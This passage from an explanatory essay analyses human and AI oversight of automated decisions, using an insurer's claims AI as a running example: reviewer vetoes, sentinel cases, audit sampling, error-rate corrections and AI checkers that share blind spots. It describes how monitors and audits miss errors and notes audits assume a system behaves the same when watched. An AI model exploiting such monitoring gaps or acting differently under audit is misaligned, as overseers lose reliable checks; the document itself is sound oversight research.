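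Blocked claims also need a time limit. If the second checkers can handle 420 claims a month and reviewers block 512, the backlog grows by 92 a month and exceeds a month's work within half a year. A reviewer could then defeat a claim just by blocking it. When the time limit passes, the insurer could let the AI's answer stand, which would be right for 77% of blocked claims in the example. This default is sensible when the reviewer suspects an error, but not when the payment may be illegal.

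The insurer must also decide whether the reviewer can block the second check's answer. Allowing only one veto per claim prevents the reviewer from blocking answers until they get the one they want, which would effectively give them an override again.

### Reasons, stated grounds and limits on number

A reviewer who is allowed to reject anything that feels wrong will probably reject too much. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two narrower reasons for letting a person override a rule: errors in the data and unusual facts about the case. At an insurer, these might include a file that belongs to another customer, a lapsed policy, or a plumber's letter that the AI overlooked. Somebody else can check each of these more easily than a feeling that £1,200 is a lot for a carpet.

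Suppose that restricting vetoes to such grounds halves the hit rate to 30% but cuts the false rejection rate to 0.3%. The reviewer would then block only 89 claims, including 60 that the AI had got wrong. With the same 90% accurate second check, 149 errors would remain, 18 more than under the unrestricted veto, but the insurer would need only 89 second checks instead of 512. Even letting the reviewer override the AI would now help, leaving 169 errors. Whether a list of grounds has this effect needs testing, but a lower hit rate can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces false alarms.

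A written reason lets the insurer check whether the reviewer found the real fault. When an overseer rejects a faulty answer, *Beyond accuracy* separately records whether it named the requirement that the answer violated, because a generally suspicious overseer may reject the answer without having found the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. If only rejections need a reason, accepting becomes easier than rejecting. But writing 10,000 reasons a month is expensive, and because false rejections are the main problem here, some extra effort before rejecting may be useful.

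Another option is to limit how many answers a person can reject. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company where an AI set how much stock went into each machine. Compared with workers who couldn't override the AI, those who could do so without limit reduced inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. Another group could reduce the AI's figure for at most two products per machine. They reduced inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because they chose better products to override. The limit helped most for experienced workers and for products with growing sales. The car-parts merchants' overrides had also helped on products with growing sales.

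A person with a limited number of overrides has to decide when to save one. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, show that the best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the expected value of keeping the override for a future case. Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two claims to go. If half of all claims offer no gain and the other half offer £400 on average, the override is worth an expected £200 on the last claim, so the reviewer should use it on the first only if the gain exceeds £200. Reviewers should hold their overrides longer when a few cases offer enormous gains than when the gains are all similar.

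Real caseworkers may not ration their overrides this way. Pokharel and colleagues found that override rates in St. Louis homelessness services peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and the timing of new cases could explain this. A reviewer who has used up a monthly allowance by the 20th cannot stop a serious error on the 25th, so a limit is better suited to ordinary disagreements than to cases of danger or illegality.

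### Vetoes that accuracy does not measure

Someone may have a good reason to block a correct answer; a patient, for example, can refuse a treatment that would have worked. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that a patient or clinician must be able to stop an AI's output from taking clinical effect until a person has reviewed it, however well the system performs. The break-even rule cannot settle whether patients should have this power, because it counts every refusal of a correct recommendation as a mistake.

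The law can be a separate reason for a veto. *Human supervision and decision-support* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, lists consent, necessity for a contract and explicit legal authority as grounds for automated processing. If none of them applies, the insurer has a reason to stop the AI's decision even if the amount is correct. A court order freezing a customer's payments would also be a reason to stop it.

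Each of these vetoes should go to someone who can judge the reason for it. A lawyer should check that the court order exists and applies to this customer, since people can be wrong about the law too. It would be pointless to send the order to a second checker who only looks at whether £1,200 is the right amount. When the reason is lack of consent, the veto belongs to the customer or patient, who does not have to prove that refusing is wise.

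Vetoes based on values are harder to check than those based on suspected errors. A handler may think it cruel to enforce a filing deadline against someone whose husband has just died. If the insurer agrees, it should decide whether to relax the deadline for all bereaved customers, so that the result doesn't depend on which handler gets the file. It should also record these vetoes separately from suspected errors. Otherwise a reviewer with a poor record can explain every bad rejection as a matter of conscience, and the insurer may mistake a humane reviewer for an inaccurate one.

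### What judges did with the power to override

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in one American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing before trial and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the results of the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone. The court assigned judges to shifts more or less at random, so the lenient judges saw similar defendants to the other judges. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges did not look inaccurate merely for being more lenient or more severe.

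On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had released everybody, an estimated 14.7% of them would have done so.

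The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it at least as often as their colleagues and used the information it also had in much the same way. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warning signs in the pretrial report. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges released fewer people, but the better judges did not. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

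The evidence suggests that the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for some other value. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted offences by their cost to society, and judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness. Elsewhere, overrides have made racial disparities worse. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes evidence from Kentucky that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

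*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reports that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin nevertheless treated discretion as a safeguard, accepting risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Public scrutiny may not make judges use that discretion better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

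The evidence from child protection is more favourable. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, with or without an algorithm's risk score that they could ignore. Injury-related hospital admissions among the children were 21% lower when the teams had the score. Letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so the trial didn't test it, but the researchers estimate that it would probably have done worse than the teams with the score.

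The social workers' task gave them several advantages over the bail judges. The algorithm predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. They also knew about the current allegation and discussed each case as a group. The bail judges mostly worked from a written report, and their algorithm predicted what the law required them to consider.

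### Granting override rights by track record

If only a minority of people improve on the AI, an organisation could limit override rights to those who have shown that they can. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that Malaysia's proposed right to human review would similarly require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to overrule the AI. For overrides meant to correct errors, the break-even rule provides a measurable standard of competence.

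The bail study supports the idea, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But the idea is hard to apply, because Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performs, even though the average judge handled about 600 cases. Credentials are a poor substitute for these estimates, since years of experience and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one did worse.

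An insurer could collect better evidence by letting reviewers mark claims they would override, without changing the decisions, and then establishing the right answers. If all errors are equally serious, a reviewer qualifies for the veto when more than half of their proposed overrides are right. For a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, the insurer would need about 100 marked claims to be reasonably confident that the true figure is above 50%. If twenty reviewers share the insurer's workload, each would mark about 26 claims a month, so reaching 100 would take around four months. Some reviewers will reach 60% by luck, so the insurer should confirm the result on a second batch before granting the veto.

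The veto could cover only the kinds of case in which a person does well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of another set of bail decisions, in which Rambachan found that using an algorithm where judges made systematic mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was better to replace all their decisions depended on policy preferences. An insurer might let a former plumber overrule the AI on claims for burst pipes but not on claims for stolen jewellery.

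Override rights should also expire when the AI changes. When Angelova and colleagues compared the same judges with a more sophisticated algorithm, the share who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. They also suggest giving algorithms the relevant information the best judges use. That could improve everyone's decisions, but it would remove some of the advantage that earned those judges the right to override.

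## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

The comparison of overrides and vetoes kept the reviewer's hit rate at 60% even when the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%. That is probably too high for the lower error rate. If twenty reviewers split the insurer's 10,000 claims, each sees about ten wrong answers a month at the higher error rate and two or three at the lower one. People get worse at spotting things they seldom see, and have less reason to look for them.

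### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare things the prevalence effect. In the original experiments (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images somewhat like airport X-rays and missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same when people looked for a tool among other objects. Misses rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did.

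A second group in that experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. Many of the extra misses were apparently slips by people who noticed the tool just after answering "absent". Responses took less than three seconds on average, so a reviewer who spends six minutes on a claim should make fewer such slips.

Slips do not explain everything, though. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no clear effect on people's ability to tell targets from other things, but it made them require more evidence before reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the figure. Few of the studies tested targets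 rarer than 1%, the range that reviewers of a very accurate AI would face.

A reviewer who demands more evidence before rejecting a claim misses more errors but also rejects fewer right answers. The table compares this reviewer with one who accepts half the claims without reading them, using the AI that gets 2% of claims wrong. The second row assumes that the reviewer is as good as before at telling right claims from wrong ones, and that their suspicions follow the bell curves of standard signal detection theory.

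| Reviewer | Hit rate | False rejection rate | Wrong decisions with overrides | Wrong decisions with a veto and a 90% accurate second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 60% | 4% | 472 | 131 |
| Demands more evidence | 40% | 1.2% | 238 | 140 |
| Accepts half the claims unread | 30% | 2% | 336 | 166 |

The AI alone makes 200 errors. When the reviewer has a veto, demanding more evidence adds nine errors but saves the insurer 314 second checks a month, which might be worthwhile. It would not be at an airport, where missing a bomb is much worse than opening a harmless bag. Accepting claims unread is harder to defend because it halves the benefit of the veto. When the reviewer can override the AI, both changes reduce the harm because this reviewer was already making the output worse. An insurer should therefore pay to keep reviewers attentive only after establishing that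 the attentive reviewer passes the break-even rule.

Some kinds of error can also be much rarer than the overall error rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An insurer's reviewers might notice the inflated repair bills they see every week but miss the one claim in a thousand that the AI has checked against the wrong policy.

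### Less effort with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people also try less hard when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate their system was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

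| Recruiter's assistance | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application | Share of AI recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| AI that is always right | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

These figures combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each system. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a statistically significant difference. Their one-point advantage in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It approached significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

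Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI worked about as long as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI worked longer. This suggests that the weaker AI made people work harder, which is slightly different from the standard reading of the experiment as a warning that good AI makes people lazy.

Inattention was not their main problem either. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that they would have scored 85% by leaving the AI's answers unchanged. They departed from about a quarter of its recommendations, and the table's figures imply that only about 30% of those departures were right. Dell’Acqua suggests that a firm may sometimes get better results from a worse AI. Here, switching to the worse AI would have gained one point, which is statistically doubtful, while using the better AI's answers unchanged would have gained about ten.

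Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because recruiters were told not only different percentages but also that one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well". He is more confident in the result on time and effort, which is the one that matters for a reviewer whose checking does improve the output.

Reviewers can have rational reasons to check less, even if they are not lazy and do not trust the AI too much. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who weigh the benefit of a correct result against the effort of checking it. Some of these workers check less than their employer would want. In the model, a small change in a worker's or an AI's ability can also switch the worker from checking the AI's answers to accepting them all. If real reviewers behave this way, an insurer may get little warning before its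 reviewers stop checking.

### Why paying for accuracy gets so expensive

Bastani and Cachon found that the more reliable an AI is, the more it costs to keep reviewers checking it by paying them for good results. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager may therefore delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or use the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

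Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors and costs the reviewer c(e) in time and tedium. The employer cannot observe the effort, only whether the final answer is right, which happens with probability:

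1 − p + p·q(e)

Suppose the insurer pays an amount R for every claim that ends up right. Extra effort increases the reviewer's pay only when the AI is wrong, so its expected reward is proportional to p. The reviewer stops trying harder at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it earns:

R·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′ and c′ are the rates at which the hit rate and the cost rise with effort. To sustain the same effort as p falls, R must rise in proportion to 1/p.

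Suppose the hit rate equals the reviewer's effort, e, which costs the reviewer £5 × e² per claim. A 60% hit rate then costs the reviewer £1.80. To get the reviewer to choose that effort, the insurer must pay £300 for each correct claim if the AI gets 2% wrong, and £1,200 if it gets 0.5% wrong. At the £300 rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread collects an average of £294 per claim and one who makes the effort collects £297.60, so nearly all the money rewards the reviewer for the AI's accuracy.

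Yin and colleagues prove that, as errors become rarer, the necessary payment grows without limit under any scheme based only on whether the final answers are right, including schemes that use random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers. Their lower bound for these schemes grows much more slowly than the payment under the simple scheme, however. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the bound rises by about 35%, whereas the payment under the simple scheme quadruples.

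The result also depends on a rule that pay can never be negative. A £300 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive as the £300 reward and would cost the reviewer an average of only £2.40 per claim. But few people would take a job in which they would owe £1,200 for missing four errors in a month of 500 claims.

Alternatively, the insurer could pay reviewers only when they correctly reject a wrong answer from the AI, offering £300 each time, or £1,200 with the better AI. The average payment would be £3.60 per claim in both cases. The theorem doesn't cover this scheme because the payment depends on the AI's original answer as well as the final one. But a reviewer with the better AI would get only two or three chances a month to earn the bonus, which may not be very motivating.

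### Sentinel cases

Yin and colleagues propose creating more chances. The employer turns a share ρ of the cases into sentinel cases by deliberately replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one. It knows the right answer to these cases and pays a bonus b for each one that the reviewer gets right. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the best level of effort now satisfies:

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

The bonus needed no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of the cases are sentinels, a bonus of £120 sustains the 60% hit rate whether the AI gets 2% of claims wrong or 0.5%. The insurer could also halve the share of sentinels and double the bonus to get the same hit rate.

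To have 10,000 real claims reviewed at this rate, the insurer would need about 526 sentinels a month. The bonuses would cost about £38,000, and reading the sentinels would take 53 hours. The bonuses and reading time stay the same as the AI improves, but the reviewers catch fewer real errors. With the 2% error rate, they catch 120 a month, at about £320 in bonuses for each. With the 0.5% rate, they catch 30, at about £1,260 each. Sentinels stop the bonuses needed to keep reviewers attentive from growing without limit, but the insurer may still decide that too few errors remain to justify the expense.

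Sentinels should also reduce the prevalence effect. Reviewers would find wrong answers in about 6.9% of the cases they saw with the first AI and 5.5% with the better one, so their work would feel much the same after an upgrade.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- reviewers know the bonus and the share of sentinels
- they choose how hard to work before they can tell whether a case is a sentinel
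- sentinels are as easy or hard to catch as real errors
- reviewers care only about pay and effort
- checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

In simulations, Yin and colleagues tested a version of the scheme for data labelling in which the employer also chooses which cases people label. This version cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on election survey data and 70% on protein data. A formula determined the labellers' effort, so the results show only that the scheme works if people behave as the model assumes.

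### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports already use planted errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that the system gives screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare.

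Some evidence suggests that trained screeners detect threats better when they encounter more of them. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which US airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

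Becker and colleagues tested planting extra targets among ordinary ones, as airports do. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the ordinary Ts without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting increased the hit rate for ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. A final experiment suggested that planting helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone could not explain the benefit.

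When all the planted targets were Ts, students got no better at finding Os, which they were also looking for. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, which may explain the result. An insurer that copies last year's AI errors into its sentinels may therefore train reviewers to find only those kinds of error. It would need to vary the sentinels and add new kinds of error as it discovers them, but it cannot plant a kind that nobody has thought of.

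The evidence on false alarms is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier project tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their target was a letter T, which is hard to mistake for anything else. It is much easier for a reviewer to wrongly suspect a doubtful insurance claim.

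In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An insurer could give immediate feedback on sentinels, as airports do, and report the results of ordinary claims in batches. But the effect of batched feedback is uncertain because the evidence on it comes from a single publication.

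### Running sentinels without causing new errors

A reviewer who gets a bonus for catching sentinels and no penalty for false alarms could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. Suppose the reviewer in the running example only lowers their standard of evidence until they catch 70% of errors. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier table, their false rejection rate rises to about 6.9%. The veto with a second check then leaves 142 wrong decisions instead of 131, and second checks rise from 512 to 820. The insurer could discourage this by mixing in claims that it knows the AI got right and reducing the bonus when a reviewer rejects one.

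Reviewers may also learn to recognise the sentinels, perhaps because the planted errors are cruder than real ones or the files have odd dates. If they could recognise half of them at a glance, only the other half would give them a reason to examine ordinary claims, and their hit rate on real errors would fall to about 30%. They would catch all the obvious sentinels and 30% of the rest, so their hit rate on sentinels would be about 65%. The insurer would think its reviewers had improved even though they were catching half as many real errors as before. To detect this, it could compare results on sentinels with results on real errors that are discovered later.

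The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a customer. With a 60% hit rate, reviewers would approve about 210 of the 526 sentinels each month, compared with the 80 real errors they miss. The system must stop every sentinel after the review, whatever the reviewer decided. At an airport, the test bomb exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it doesn't let a bomb onto a plane. The insurer could get similar protection by using copies of old claims, with the names and dates changed, that are not connected to the payment system. It should also leave these copies out of its error statistics and the data it uses to train the next AI.

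Yin and colleagues mention that employers who can't alter the AI's answers could instead add cases that the AI is known to get wrong. These errors are genuine and may be harder for reviewers to recognise as plants. However, the added cases can make the workload unrepresentative, with too many of the kinds of cases that are difficult for the AI.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can pay full attention and still miss an error because they are out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

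Before the endoscopists began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The two periods involved different patients, and nobody randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI in the second period. The endoscopists were also busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so haste or fatigue could explain some of the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, which might be easier to reverse.

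Regular practice without the AI, the usual proposal, may not be enough by itself. The endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies unaided after the AI was introduced. If the AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may work better when people find out what they missed, which an ordinary colonoscopy seldom reveals.

An insurer could fairly easily have each of its twenty handlers decide ten claims a month before seeing the AI's answer, then compare their decisions with the right ones once the insurer has established them. At 45 minutes a claim, this would take 150 hours a month in total. It would not lower the quality of the output if customers still received the AI's answers. Sending out the handlers' answers instead would add about 12 errors a month, because handlers get 8% of claims wrong and the AI 2%. The results would also show whether the handlers'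 unaided accuracy was declining, and new staff would get practice in deciding claims, which they might otherwise never have.

Practice is harder to separate from patient care in a colonoscopy, because anything the endoscopist misses can harm a real patient. Endoscopists could practise on recorded examinations with known findings, or a second person could watch the AI's display and point out anything the endoscopist has missed before the examination ends.

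## Auditing a sample of decisions

At six minutes a claim, reviewing all 10,000 decisions takes the insurer's staff 1,000 hours a month. Auditing a random 500 of them takes 50 hours. The audit happens after the AI's answers have gone out, so a careless auditor can't make them worse. But an audit prevents very few of the month's errors.

### What an audit can and cannot do

A random sample of 500 claims contains about ten of the AI's 200 mistakes. An auditor with the same 60% hit rate as the reviewer would find six of them. If the insurer corrected all six, 194 would remain. The auditor would also flag about 20 claims that the AI had decided correctly, so the insurer should check a flagged claim again before reopening it.

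The insurer uses its 50 hours to estimate the error rate across all 10,000 claims. With that estimate, an overseer can decide whether to keep, restrict, replace or suspend the system, and can answer for the decision.

Audits can also deter cheating. An inflated claim that gets past the AI has a 5% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a 60% chance of being caught, or 3% overall. The penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain for cheating to lose money on average. Audits are better at deterring a vendor from quietly switching to a cheaper model, because they measure the quality of everything the vendor supplies.

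All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone audits it.

### How many decisions to check

If the AI gets a share p of claims wrong, the chance that a random sample of n claims contains at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows how many claims the insurer must audit for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the auditor recognises only 60% of errors, p in the formula becomes 0.6p.

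| AI's error rate | Audits needed if the auditor recognises every error | Audits needed with a 60% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The same formula gives the "rule of three". If an audit of n cases finds no failures, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. No failures in 300 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1%. The 3% limit for the Boston clinic's 100 conversations also came from this rule.

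The rule applies to an auditor who never misses a failure. If the auditor catches only 60% of failures, a clean audit of 300 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. This auditor would also wrongly flag about 12 of every 300 correct claims, so they would hardly ever report a clean audit. The rule is most useful for unmistakable failures, such as a payment to the wrong person.

### When the auditor is less accurate than the system

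If one of the insurer's handlers audits the AI, most disagreements between the two will come from the handler's mistakes, as the earlier figures showed. The audit can still produce a usable estimate if the insurer knows how often the handler makes each kind of mistake.

The auditor flags a share d of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false rejection rate):

flagged rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

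Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

In the running example, d is 60% and f is 4%. The auditor correctly flags 1.2% of all claims and wrongly flags 3.92%, for a total of 5.12%. That total is more than twice the AI's true error rate, which the correction recovers: (5.12 − 4) / (60 − 4) = 2%.

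The uncorrected rate is also a poor guide to changes in the AI's error rate. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the flagged rate would rise only from 5.12% to 6.24%, which a manager could easily dismiss as noise.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error. If the insurer knows d and f exactly, the standard error of the corrected estimate is:

√(flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / n) / (d − f)

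With 500 audits, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2% error rate. About one time in ten, the auditor would flag fewer than 20 of the 500 claims, which would make the corrected error rate negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 6,200 audits, compared with about 780 if the auditor were always right.

Negative estimates appear in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports them in three of four cases on a film dataset, where the checker's false alarm rate was estimated from only three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Doing so is sensible for a single estimate, but an insurer that did it every month and averaged the results would overstate the error rate.

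The correction also depends heavily on f. Suppose the insurer believes that f is 4%. If f is really 5%, the estimate rises from 2% to 3.75%. If f is really 3%, the estimate falls to 0.25%, one eighth of the AI's true error rate.

To measure f, the insurer needs claims that it already knows the AI got right. Sentinel cases can be used to measure the hit rate, but not f. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the extra uncertainty. If the insurer measures f on 500 claims with known answers, the standard error can't fall below about 1.5 points, however many claims the auditor then checks. Reducing this part of the uncertainty to 0.5 points would take about 4,700 known answers. But if the insurer can establish the right answer to a claim, it can do so for a random 780 claims and measure the AI's error rate directly. With an auditor this weak, the correction is only worth using if d and f are already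 known from other work.

It takes less work to send only the flagged claims to the independent second check described earlier, which is right 90% of the time. Counting only the errors that both confirm lowers the hit rate to 54% but cuts the false rejection rate to 0.4%. The insurer then needs about 2,020 audits and 103 second checks, or 280 hours of work, compared with 620 hours for 6,200 audits by the first auditor alone. A mistake in estimating f also matters less, because f is much smaller.

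### Better reference standards

The reference standard is the answer that an auditor treats as correct. As the arithmetic above shows, improving this standard is usually more useful than auditing more cases.

Sometimes the best standard for judging a decision is what happens later. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes how Poland's cervical screening programme audited smears that its laboratories had reported as negative. The auditors matched the screening records to the national cancer registry to find women who developed cancer within 42 months. They mixed each woman's smear with two others so that the reviewers wouldn't know which was hers. Three pathologists with 30 years' experience then examined the smears independently, and a result stood if at least two agreed.

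The second reading was necessary because some of the smears contained no abnormal cells. In those cases the laboratory had read the slide correctly, even though the woman had cancer or soon would. An insurer would face the same problem if it paid a customer and later found that they were a fraudster. The payment was a mistake, but possibly not one that anybody could have detected from the file.

Later outcomes are also slow to arrive and incomplete. A customer whose claim the AI wrongly refuses may complain, but one it overpays probably won't. If the insurer counted only the errors that customers reported, nearly all of the AI's mistakes would appear to be wrongful refusals.

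When no later outcome will show whether a decision was right, an organisation can ask a panel of experts to judge it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the result can depend on the panel. They asked 51 high-school students to label 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an AI. Judged by the labels in the public dataset that supplied the X-rays, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

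The AI had learned from labels in the same dataset. Where a label was wrong and the AI had learned the same error, students gained a point for accepting the AI's answer and lost one for correcting it. The panel may also have been wrong. Its members often disagreed before they conferred, and Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may simply have graded more severely than the original labelers.

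Auditors should be able to mark a decision "unclear". If an insurer audits 500 claims and finds 10 wrong and another 20 on which competent people disagree, it should report an error rate between 2% and 6%. Requiring auditors to mark those 20 right or wrong would hide most of the uncertainty.

Some questions are much easier to check than to answer. Valuing water damage takes judgement, but anyone can look up whether the policy was in force on the day of the leak, whether the invoice exists and whether the figures add up. Suppose 40% of the AI's errors are ones that such simple checks would reveal, and an auditor can identify them with near certainty. With 500 audits, the insurer could estimate their rate (0.8% of claims) with a standard error of 0.4 points, much smaller than the 1.8 points for errors in general. It would learn nothing about the other 60%, although a sudden rise in simple errors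 is a good reason to look for more complicated ones.

### Using AI to check AI

A second AI could read all 10,000 claims at little cost, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that in tests with a variety of errors it catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% of right answers, but that half of the claims AI's real mistakes come from a misreading that both systems make. The checker then catches only 45% of the real mistakes and flags 1.88% of all claims. If the insurer applies the correction using the 90% from the tests, it estimates an error rate of about 1% when the true rate is 2%.

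*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that, in a commercial system that handled customers' transactions, the AI checker caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help there, because there are no flags to scale up.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends using a checker from a different model family when comparing vendors, citing evidence that AI judges favour their own output. In one of its tests, an AI judge gave different verdicts on 16.2% of items when rerun, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Using a different vendor is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies can still misread the same clause.

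An organisation that changes its AI, such as an insurer upgrading its claims AI, should also measure its checker again, because the checker's hit rate and false alarm rate can differ from one AI to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one AI judge to grade two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's hit rate and its false alarm rate, d − f in the notation used here, was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Reusing one model's rates for the other can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the better model came out worse with high confidence.

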